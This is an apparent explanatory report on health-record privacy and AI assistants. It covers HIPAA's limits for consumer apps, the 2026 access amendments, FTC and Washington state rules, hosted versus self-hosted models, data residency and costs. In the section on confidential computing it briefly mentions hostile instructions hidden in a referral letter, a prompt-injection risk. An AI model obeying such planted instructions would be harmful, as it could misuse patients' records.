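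## Health assistants that patients use on their own

Patients can use an assistant without going through a clinic. The pregnant patient who asked about ibuprofen could copy her hospital record into a consumer app and ask the same question. HIPAA wouldn't normally cover the app's copy, so she would depend on the company's promises, the FTC and state law to protect it. From 2027, new federal rules will make such transfers faster and cheaper, but they won't extend HIPAA to the apps that receive the records.

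### How a record reaches an app

A typical transfer works like this:

1. The patient opens the app and picks her hospital from a list.
2. The hospital's login page appears. She signs in and approves the request.
3. The hospital's record system gives the app an access token that opens only her record.
4. The app copies her medicines, test results and notes. It may come back for updates until the token expires or she cancels it.

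Cancelling the token stops the app from copying new records, but it doesn't delete the ones the app already has. Many app developers also hire an intermediary to maintain the links to thousands of hospitals, so one approval can create a new copy of the patient's records at each company.

HIPAA covers a patient's record in an app that her hospital offers, but usually not in one she chooses herself. According to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026), the amended Privacy Rule makes this distinction explicit, and one technology company may offer both kinds of service. Under HHS guidance from 2019, the hospital isn't liable for what an app the patient chose later does with her data.

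| Question | Hospital's copy | Consumer app's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Can the holder use it to sell advertising? | Generally only with her signed authorisation | Depends on the company's promises and state law |
| Who sets the security standard? | HIPAA's Security Rule | The FTC, through its general powers, and state law |
| Can she have it erased? | HIPAA gives her no such right | Yes in Washington State; elsewhere it varies |
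| Can she sue under the privacy law itself? | No | Yes in Washington, if she lost money or property |

Although the patient loses some protections, the last two rows show that in Seattle she gains rights over the app's copy of her data that she never had over the hospital's.

### The November 2026 amendments

HHS told GAO that the old privacy standards could limit or discourage patients' access to their own records. The amended rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, and hospitals must comply by July 19. They must then answer a patient's request for records as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, down from 30. Gayed notes that the limit applies even to paper files in an offsite archive. A hospital can extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing within the first 15 days, so the longest lawful wait is 45 days.

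The rule also defines a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. A patient's right of access now expressly includes receiving the record through such an app, if the hospital can produce it in that form.

In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal court held that HIPAA's fee limits covered patients' requests for their own records but not requests to send records to someone else. A hospital could therefore have treated a transfer to a patient's app as a delivery to a third party, outside those limits. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well, calls the app transfer a "first party request". On that reading, it is legally similar to the patient collecting the record herself.

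| The hospital may | The hospital may not |
|---|---|
| Check the patient's identity | Use a check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable |
| Refuse a connection that would endanger its own systems | Refuse because it distrusts the app's privacy policy |
| Charge for copying paper records | Charge for access through a portal, personal health app or certified interface |
| Withhold psychotherapy notes | Withhold the record because she owes the hospital money |

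Some of these limits predate the amendments. The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, written before the final rule, described refusing access through an app as a violation unless the app would endanger the hospital's systems. The ban on refusing an app for its privacy practices comes from the 2019 guidance. A hospital worried about an app can still show a short, factual warning before the patient approves the transfer.

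The limit on identity checks will probably matter more than the limit on fees. Gayed reports that HHS expects the fee changes to save patients only about $1.47 million a year nationwide, which suggests that fees stopped few of them from getting their records. Making a sick person fax a utility bill is a bigger obstacle. But if the checks are weak, an abusive partner could get past the login and send the whole record to an app on another phone. A portal login with a second factor, such as a code sent to the patient's phone, seems a reasonable compromise.

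### When sharing counts as a breach

The main federal rule written for health records in consumer apps is the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. It applies to companies that offer personal health records outside HIPAA, and to some of their partners and contractors. To be covered, a record must be electronic, be managed mainly for the individual, and be technically able to draw information from more than one source.

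That last condition is easy to meet. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) explains that an app qualifies if it collects information from users and can also sync with a fitness tracker. The second source doesn't have to supply health information. An app where people enter their blood sugar levels could qualify because it also reads dates from the phone's calendar.

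The policy statement also treated an app's disclosure of sensitive health information without the user's authorisation as a breach of security. The FTC wrote this interpretation into the rule in 2024. A company that sends details of patients' medicines to an advertising network without permission must therefore tell those patients, just as it would if a hacker had stolen the data. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify them and the FTC without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The notice to patients must identify any third parties the company knows received the data.

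When the FTC issued the statement in 2021, it had never enforced the rule, which dated from 2009. It brought its first case under the rule in February 2023, against the drug-discount company GoodRx. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had told Facebook, Google and other companies about users' medicines and health conditions. Without admitting wrongdoing, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

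Most leaks of this kind come from ordinary marketing software. A developer adds a tracker, a small piece of code from an advertising or analytics company, to count visitors. Whenever someone opens a screen, the tracker sends that company a record of the event and a number that identifies the phone or browser. If the screen's address contains "sertraline-pregnancy", the company learns what the person asked about. The names developers give to events can be just as revealing. In an earlier case against the period-tracking app Flo, the FTC alleged that the app had sent an event called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN".

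The safest design has no outside trackers on any screen where a user can enter or see health information. The company can count visits with its own software and give events neutral names, such as "screen 4". It should also check what data the finished app sends, because outside code libraries sometimes include trackers that the developers didn't ask for.

The rule requires a company to notify people after unauthorised sharing, but it doesn't ban sharing that a user has authorised, so much depends on what she understood when she tapped "agree". It's also unclear how far the rule covers general chatbots. A chatbot that pulls in hospital records and fitness data looks very much like a personal health record, but one that receives only a typed sentence about the antidepressant sertraline looks much less like one, even though that sentence may be just as private. For ordinary chats, the FTC would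 more likely rely on its general power against deception, as it did with BetterHelp.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State passed its My Health My Data Act in 2023, and its main duties took effect in March 2024 (June for small businesses). The act protects any information linked to a person that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes health information that a company infers from other data, so an app that guesses a pregnancy from shopping habits holds protected data. The act covers Washington residents and people whose data a company handles in the state. It exempts PHI under HIPAA, so it mostly applies to health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

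Consent works in layers:

- A company may collect health data without separate consent only as far as necessary to provide what the user asked for. Any other collection needs consent for a stated purpose.
- Sharing the data needs a second consent, separate from the first, unless the sharing is necessary for the service she requested.
- Selling the data needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year.

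Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreeing through a screen designed to trick the user. A good app would ask the patient with the ibuprofen question for separate permissions to read her record and answer her questions, to share data with a fitness company, and to use her chats for training. The last two would be off by default, and the assistant would still work if she refused them.

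The app doesn't necessarily need the second consent to send her question to an outside model provider, because the act lets a company use a processor under a contract that limits what the processor does with the data. A provider that used the questions to improve its own models would go beyond that role and would probably need its own consent. Consumer apps therefore have a reason to buy model access on business terms, even though no one has to sign a BAA.

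The right to deletion is unusually broad. When a user asks, the company must delete their health data from its records, including archives and backups, and tell every processor, affiliate and third party that received the data to delete it too. The company normally has 45 days to respond, but it can take up to six months to delete data from backups. A company that keeps yearly backups can't meet the six-month deadline unless it can delete one user's data from them.

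Developers have two practical ways to comply. They can let every backup expire within, for example, 90 days and keep a list of deletions, as a clinic might under the GDPR. Or they can encrypt each user's data with its own key and destroy the key when that user leaves, which makes the data unreadable in every backup at once. Whether destroying a key counts as deletion under the act is less certain, so a cautious company would do both. The company also needs a list of everyone who received the user's data so that it can pass on the deletion request.

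The act is also unusual in letting individuals sue. Violating it also violates Washington's consumer-protection law, which the state attorney general can enforce too. A person who sues must show harm to their "business or property", so embarrassment alone isn't enough. Courts may triple the damages, up to $25,000. In February 2025 a user brought what was widely reported as the first lawsuit under the act, accusing Amazon of collecting location data through advertising software inside other companies' apps. The harm requirement may limit the number of successful cases, but companies can't predict whether a judge will accept that private health data has monetary value.

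### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health with a waiting list in January 2026, opened it in the United States in July, and expanded it in November. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, more than 230 million people worldwide already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

The product is a separate area inside ChatGPT. As OpenAI described it at launch:

- **Storage.** ChatGPT keeps health conversations, files and connected apps apart from other chats, with additional encryption.
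- **Memory.** Health has its own memory. It may draw on ordinary chats, for example to know that the user has just moved house, but ordinary chats can't draw on Health.
- **Training.** OpenAI doesn't use conversations in Health to train its foundation models.
- **Records.** US users can connect their medical records through b.well, Valdes's company, and can also connect Apple Health and some wellness apps. Each connection needs the user's permission, and she can remove it later.

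The one-way memory helps prevent accidental disclosure. Suppose the patient uses the same account to write a job application. If her pregnancy were in the general memory, ChatGPT might mention it in the draft, and she might not notice before sending it to an employer.

These protections depend on where she types. If she asks about sertraline in an ordinary chat on a personal plan, OpenAI may use the conversation for training unless she has turned that setting off. OpenAI said ChatGPT would suggest moving a health conversation into Health, but a user can ignore the suggestion. Many health questions also come up in chats that began on another topic, such as when a request for a packing list turns into a question about flying while pregnant.

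Even with separate storage, a court can order OpenAI to preserve or produce chats, as in the New York Times case, so the product isn't confidential in the way a doctor's office is. Separate storage also doesn't improve the advice. Connecting a hospital record could make ChatGPT Health worse at responding to a crisis, because the record supplies the kind of normal test results that suppressed the crisis-line banner in one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases.

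Anthropic launched a comparable option for Claude in the same month. The table compares the two as the companies described them then.

| | ChatGPT Health | Claude with health connections |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversation takes place | A separate area with its own memory | An ordinary Claude conversation |
| First users | People on a waiting list, with free or paid plans | US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans |
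| Link to medical records | b.well | HealthEx |
| Training | Health conversations not used for foundation models | Users' health data not used |

Claude looks up the record through a connector when the user asks a question, so the user doesn't have to decide beforehand that a conversation is about health. OpenAI's separate health area makes the boundary between health and other conversations easier to see. It also makes the boundary easier to enforce, because the software can check which area a message came from instead of classifying its content.

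*Winters v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in July 2026, will probably provide little information about connected records, because the plaintiff used a version of ChatGPT without them. The complaint contains allegations, which aren't evidence of how ChatGPT Health handles a hospital record.

### Patients' control and the protection they give up

Specialists in several states treat Valdes's daughter for a rare disease, which has left Valdes with over 40 portals to keep track of. She told a conference in November 2026 that the systems had put her daughter at risk by failing to share a contraindication, a reason not to give a particular treatment. An assistant that could read all of those records might have caught it. Health Data Management reports that at the same event Lisa Bari of Innovaccer, which combines health data for other companies' software, complained of having to "retrofit a system that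 was built for billing". Both executives work for companies that benefit from record sharing, and Valdes's company, b.well, supplies ChatGPT Health's connections, but the problem is still real for families with complicated illnesses.

Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" that the amendments will help people share health data and coordinate care (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). There is also a good argument from principle. The record describes the patient's own body, and a hospital that could withhold it "for her protection" could just as easily withhold it to protect its business.

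The objection is that patients can't weigh the loss of HIPAA's protection if they don't know about it. In a 2023 Harris poll for ClearDATA, a company that sells security for health data, 81% of Americans assumed that HIPAA protected the data in health apps. The login screen may add to the confusion because it shows the hospital's name and logo just before the patient's record leaves HIPAA's protection.

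To close this gap, a Senate committee advanced a bill in August 2026 that would create HIPAA-like rules for data from health apps and wearable devices (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). The bill would also have HHS decide how the minimum necessary standard applies to data used to train or run AI models. But the committee removed a duty to tell app users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data, according to Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*. Sahha sells health-data software to app makers, so the bill would affect its customers.

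Dropping the duty to warn patients seems a mistake, because it imposed little burden and didn't restrict anyone's choices. An app can still give the warning voluntarily, just before the patient approves the transfer: "Your hospital must follow HIPAA, but we don't have to. Here is who will receive your record and how to delete it." Some patients would decline. A mother with 40 portals would probably continue, but she would know what she was agreeing to.

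## Choosing a model and where it runs

A hospital that builds its own assistant can choose the model and the servers it runs on, while patients who use a consumer app have to accept the company's choices. These choices determine which companies receive patients' data, in which countries, and who has to secure the servers.

### Four ways to run the model

The hospital can call a proprietary model through the provider's API or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, or it can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own servers or rented ones.

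| | Provider's own API | Cloud platform | Open-weight model, rented servers | Open-weight model, hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes prompts | Model provider | Cloud company or model provider | Hospital, on the cloud company's hardware | Hospital |
| Contract for PHI | BAA with the provider | BAA with the company that processes the data | BAA with the cloud company | None, unless an outside firm maintains the machines and can see PHI |
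| Who secures the model's servers | Provider | Cloud company or provider | Cloud company secures the hardware, hospital the software | Hospital |
| Models | That provider's | Several providers', but not all in every region | Any whose licence allows it | The same, if the hardware is big enough |
| Features | The widest range, minus what the BAA excludes | Depends on the platform | Whatever the hospital installs or builds | Whatever the hospital installs or builds |

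In all four cases the hospital still has to secure its own software, log-ins and records. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model may lean towards open-weight models, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

Buying a model through a cloud platform doesn't always make the cloud company the recipient of the data. Anthropic sells Claude by six routes, some with confusingly similar names:

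| Route to Claude | Who processes the data | HIPAA arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic's BAA |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's BAA, plus a HIPAA setting on the Azure subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's BAA |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google's BAA |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Not among the services Anthropic lists as HIPAA-ready |
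| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | None |

These terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, to be stored for 30 days with human review. Amazon now keeps that data and doesn't share it with model makers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, but only until December 31, 2026.

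Bedrock's retention setting applies to one region at a time. If a hospital turns storage off in Virginia and its software sends requests through Oregon, those requests follow each model's default. In regions where the hospital has turned storage off, AWS blocks requests to any model that requires storage.

The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston was early to use a cloud-hosted model. Umeton, Kwok and colleagues described in *NEJM AI* in 2024 how it offered GPT-4 to its roughly 12,500 staff through Microsoft's Azure cloud, in a private application that the institute could audit. This solved much of the privacy problem, but the institute still didn't trust the model to advise on patients, so staff could use it for administration and research but not for direct patient care. In a survey, users said they mainly used it to search notes and files and to ask general questions, and their most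 common worry was wrong answers.

### Storing data in a region and processing it there

A provider may promise to store data in a region without promising to run the model there. For the API, OpenAI offers ten regions:

| Region | Stores data there | Runs the model there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Europe (European Economic Area and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | A few models only |
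| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No |

A London clinic that selects the United Kingdom as its data region therefore keeps its stored files in Britain, but OpenAI may process its prompts abroad and store them there temporarily. If the clinic uses zero data retention, OpenAI stores almost nothing, so the regional setting protects very little. The clinic should assume that every prompt leaves the country unless its contract prohibits this.

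"In-region processing" can cover only the model's own computation, or also other work such as receiving and checking a request. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* distinguishes the model's computation on graphics processors (GPU inference) from this other processing. Eligible ChatGPT customers can choose the United States or Europe for inference, while API customers can choose either region for both kinds of processing on supported endpoints.

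Anthropic offers less choice. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, its API stores data only in the United States, and requests can run either there or anywhere in the world. The default is anywhere, so an American hospital that wants its prompts to stay in the country must change the setting and pay 10% more.

AWS's *Regional availability by models* compares Amazon's three options for where a request runs. A request can stay in one region, move among regions within a larger area such as the European Union, or run anywhere. If Amazon has to keep a copy to check for misuse, it stores it in the region that processed the request. A German hospital that uses a Europe-wide route could therefore have prompts stored in another EU country. The GDPR allows this, but it would violate a hospital policy that promises storage in Germany.

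### Sending European data to the United States

Under the GDPR, a clinic needs a legal basis to send personal data outside the European Economic Area. One such basis is a decision by the European Commission that the destination country's law protects data adequately. Its 2023 decision on the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers only American companies that join and promise to follow its rules. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

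The framework is in force but is being challenged in court. The EU Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors. The EU's lower court, the General Court, upheld the present one in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. The French politician Philippe Latombe, who brought that case, has appealed to the Court of Justice.

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This creates another problem because the FTC enforces the companies' promises, and EU law requires an independent privacy regulator. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC. The group's founder, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended the two earlier agreements,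 and the group wants the European Commission to withdraw the decision. In July, the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review it.

Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the ruling changes little in practice, because the FTC can still enforce the promises. Duball reports that a Commission official also said the ruling doesn't affect other legal tools, such as standard contractual clauses, contract terms the Commission has approved for sending data abroad. The clauses don't depend on the FTC, but a clinic that uses them must still assess whether American surveillance law undermines them. That assessment relies on the US review court whose independence Latombe disputes. If he wins on that point, the clauses will be harder to defend too.

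A German hospital should therefore have the clauses in its contract even if its provider has joined the framework, and should know how it would move processing to Europe. That move would avoid routine transfers, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can still order an American company to produce data it controls abroad.

### Texas and Florida

HIPAA doesn't forbid storing PHI abroad, but some states do. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires covered entities to ensure that electronic health records containing patient information are "physically maintained" in the United States or a US territory. Since January 1, 2026, the rule has applied to both old and new records, including those held by a cloud company. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 for knowingly using PHI for financial gain.

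The act clearly covers a copy of the Texas chart in a search index abroad, but it is less clear whether it covers a prompt that a server in another country processes and deletes within seconds. An earlier draft would have barred anyone outside the country from accessing the records, but the legislature dropped that wording, as Katten's *New Texas Law on Storage of Health Care Data* explains. Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) finds it unclear whether the storage rule also prohibits processing abroad through read-only access. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days outside the United States would be in a much weaker position than one that keeps nothing. US-only processing costs 10% more and removes most of the doubt.

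The act also affects what goes into a prompt. If a record system includes a tool that helps practitioners make treatment decisions, the tool must include the patient's biological sex as the record states it, so its developers shouldn't leave that field out of the prompt to save space or protect privacy.

In Florida, providers that use certified record systems may store patient information offsite only in the continental United States, its territories or Canada, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *A Reminder About Florida's Ban on Offshore Health Data Storage* (2026). Texas doesn't allow storage in Canada, so a hospital group with clinics in both states can't use a Canadian backup for its Texas patients.

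### How far open-weight models lag in medicine

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends heavily on the task.

| Test | Task | Best proprietary model | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medmarks, May 2026 | Questions with checkable answers | 0.66 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 0.62 (GLM 4.7) |
| Medmarks, May 2026 | Open-ended answers | 0.64 (GPT-5.2) | 0.57 (Baichuan M3) |
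| Cancer decisions, August 2026 | Matching the treatment in published cases | 0.372 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.325 (GLM-5.1) |
| KlinikeBench, September 2026 | Diagnosis after questioning a patient | 90.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 77.2% (Kimi K2.6) |
| KlinikeBench, September 2026 | The whole consultation | 29.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 23.4% (Kimi K2.6) |

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and scored them by win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others. On open-ended answers, three open-weight models outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some hospitals would have lost nothing by choosing an open-weight model. However, proprietary models used as little as a fifth of the tokens. A nurse could wait noticeably longer for a draft from an open-weight model that writes five times as much before answering.

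The cancer study, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), cautions that published cases are unusual, so failing to match their decisions doesn't show poor clinical quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched more of these decisions than GLM-5.1, but it cost 5.5 times as much and more often recommended treatments that the patient shouldn't have. For an assistant that advises on ibuprofen, recommending an unsuitable treatment matters more than failing to match a published decision.

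*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in something closer to a real consultation. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, and a language model played each patient. The model under test had 32 turns to ask questions, order examinations and record a diagnosis. To pass, it had to get the diagnosis right, complete every required action, respect the case's restrictions and ask about every required topic. The six-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.6 amounts to about 20 cases, with one attempt at each, so luck could explain part of it. The gap of more than 13 points in diagnosis is too large for luck to explain.

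Other open-weight models did far worse. DeepSeek v4 Pro diagnosed only 29.4% of patients correctly when it had to question them, but scored 34.5 points higher when given a full intake summary instead. A hospital would reach opposite conclusions about the model depending on whether it wanted an assistant to interview patients or work from the record.

The portal assistant works from the record, so the most relevant test is ArchEHR-QA, a research competition in answering patients' questions from their clinical notes. One team's report, *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), found that the open-weight MedGemma 27B came close behind much larger proprietary models in the team's own checks. But small models can do much worse on other tasks. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters scored only 0.145 out of 1 at drawing conclusions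 from health research. Large open-weight models were competitive, though they may have seen some of the test material in training.

A good open-weight model is probably close enough to closed models to be worth testing on the hospital's own questions if a nurse checks its drafts against supplied extracts. The gap matters more if the assistant has to diagnose the patient itself.

### What 5,000 messages a day would cost

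Suppose a hospital group receives 5,000 portal messages a day. For each one, the software sends the model 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words) of instructions and record extracts. The model returns 600 tokens, including the draft and a list of the entries it used. Over 30 days, that comes to 600 million input tokens and 90 million output tokens.

At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the monthly cost is 600 × $2 + 90 × $10 = $2,100. The table applies the same calculation to list prices from October and November 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing* and from two of OpenAI's price lists.

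| Hosted model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $8,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $4,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $2,100 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $1,050 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $105 |

How much the model reasons and how much of the chart it receives can change these figures more than switching providers would. Providers charge for the text a model writes while reasoning, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning per draft would raise the $2,100 bill to $5,100. Sending 50,000 tokens of chart with every message, instead of 4,000 tokens of instructions and extracts, would raise the same $2,100 bill to $15,900, so following the minimum necessary standard also saves money here.

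A hospital that hosts its own model pays for the machines whether or not anyone is using the model. How many it needs depends mostly on memory. A model's size in bytes is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 8 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia H100, a common AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Warner and colleagues used up to eight H100s for the larger models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, more than the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s. The hospital could compress it to 4 bits, but in the Medmarks tests that consistently reduced accuracy, whereas 8-bit compression did not.

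The next table uses round, estimated figures that a hospital should replace with its own quotes: $3 an hour to rent an H100, $300,000 to buy a server with eight H100s that is used for four years, $1,080 a month for electricity, and $7,500 a month for half of an engineer's time.

| Self-hosted arrangement | Machines, per month | With the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Two rented H100s, each running a mid-sized model | $4,320 | $11,820 |
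| One rented server with eight H100s | $17,280 | $24,780 |
| One purchased server with eight H100s | $7,330 | $14,830 |

The setup for the mid-sized model includes a spare processor in case one fails, but the eight-processor setups don't. On these assumptions, every self-hosted option costs more than the most expensive hosted model once the engineer's cost is included. The rented eight-processor server would break even with the $2,100 models only at about 59,000 messages a day, if it could handle that many. At 5,000 a day, a message arrives every 17 seconds on average, and the server would be idle most of the time. Self-hosting looks better if the hospital already has suitable machines or can share them among many projects.

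### Adding one constraint at a time

The group would choose a hosted model if cost were all that mattered. Suppose it then adds three requirements, one at a time: the provider stores no prompts after replying, all processing happens in Europe, and nobody outside the hospital can retire the model.

| Option | No provider retention | Also European processing | Also a permanent version |
|---|---|---|---|
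| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's API | Out, apart from a temporary exception | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's API | Stays, with ZDR | Out | – |
| OpenAI's API | Stays, with ZDR | Stays, for supported models | Out |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Amazon Bedrock | Stays | Stays, through a European route | Out |
| Open-weight model, rented European servers | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Open-weight model, hospital's machines in Europe | Stays | Stays | Stays |

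A hospital that requires **no provider retention** can't use the Fable models, because Anthropic requires 30 days of data storage for them on every cloud platform. If the hospital reads its requirement strictly, it would also have to reject the rest of Anthropic's API, because Anthropic may keep flagged prompts even under zero data retention (ZDR). Amazon Bedrock can also host open-weight models. Amazon stores flagged requests to OpenAI's other models for 30 days, but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models.

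**European processing.** Anthropic's own API is unsuitable because it can't confine processing to Europe. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 is still available through Amazon Bedrock. An answer on the user forum AWS re:Post says Bedrock's European route doesn't share prompts with Anthropic, but the hospital should confirm this in Amazon's contract. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists cross-region routes for the United States and the whole world, but none for Europe. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing of its recent models, and customers must first get approval for tighter data controls. New models may also reach Europe late. OpenAI's regional list of November 6 didn't yet include GPT-6.2.

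No proprietary model offers **a permanent version**. OpenAI's price list already marks the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as deprecated, meaning the company plans to retire it. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's default version as "gpt-6-astra", without a date, so a hospital that records only the name can't show later that the model stayed the same. With an open-weight model, the hospital can keep the file and check its digital fingerprint to confirm that it hasn't changed. It also has to keep the compression and the software that runs the model unchanged, since a change to either can alter the answers.

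A hospital should check whether it needs the third requirement before paying for it. A company preparing a medical device for authorisation may need a version that lasts for years. A drafting tool that nurses supervise may need only a good set of test questions and a few months' notice before a version is retired, in which case OpenAI and Bedrock remain options. A permanent version also keeps its faults, including anything it learned from drug advice that has since changed.

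### What confidential computing protects

A hospital that rents servers may worry that the cloud company's administrators could read prompts in the machine's memory. Confidential computing addresses this by encrypting the memory while the program runs. The hospital's software releases the key to the patient data only after using remote attestation to confirm that the program is the one the hospital approved.

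The program inside the protected system still reads the prompt in plain text, and if it writes prompts to an ordinary log, those copies are not protected. The encryption also doesn't stop a thief with a nurse's password, hostile instructions in a referral letter, or a wrong answer about ibuprofen. Someone with physical access to the machine may also get past it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from protected systems by Intel and AMD.

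The hospital still needs a BAA with the cloud company, just as it would if the company only stored encrypted PHI.

### Whether self-hosting is safer

When a hospital runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't send patient data to a model provider. The provider has no 30-day copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand, and no outside reviewer reads a flagged message about an overdose. This may be reason enough to run the model locally if the hospital has promised patients or research partners that their notes won't leave the building.

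But the prompts were only ever a copy. The full records sit in the hospital's own systems, and an attacker who gets into those has no need of the model provider. Self-hosting adds another server with access to the records, and the hospital takes over the work that the provider used to do:

- **Patching.** The software that serves the model needs urgent updates like any other. Warner and colleagues ran their open-weight models with vLLM, a popular free program. Researchers have found flaws in some of its versions that could let an attacker run code on the server.
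- **Checking downloads.** Some older model file formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. The hospital should use a safer format, download from the developer's official page and verify the file.
- **Monitoring.** Nobody outside will notice that a stolen key is sending requests at three in the morning.
- **Misuse checks.** A self-hosted model comes without the provider's classifiers. The hospital has to decide what staff and patients may ask and how it will detect abuse.
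- **Logs and backups.** Serving software may write prompts to disk unless someone turns that off, and the Security Rule applies to those files too.

A large hospital with a round-the-clock security team can protect a model it runs itself, and self-hosting may well be safer for it. A four-doctor practice that self-hosts would probably replace a small risk at the provider with a larger one on its own server. Renting a server doesn't help the practice much, because the cloud company secures the building and hardware but leaves the practice to secure the model software.

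The hospital could choose a different setup for each task. It could run a small local model to remove names and detect crises, since both jobs need the patient's original words, and send only the selected extracts to a hosted model for drafting. The local model would have to pass its own tests, but it could run on one or two processors. If it failed in use, the software could hold the message for a nurse.
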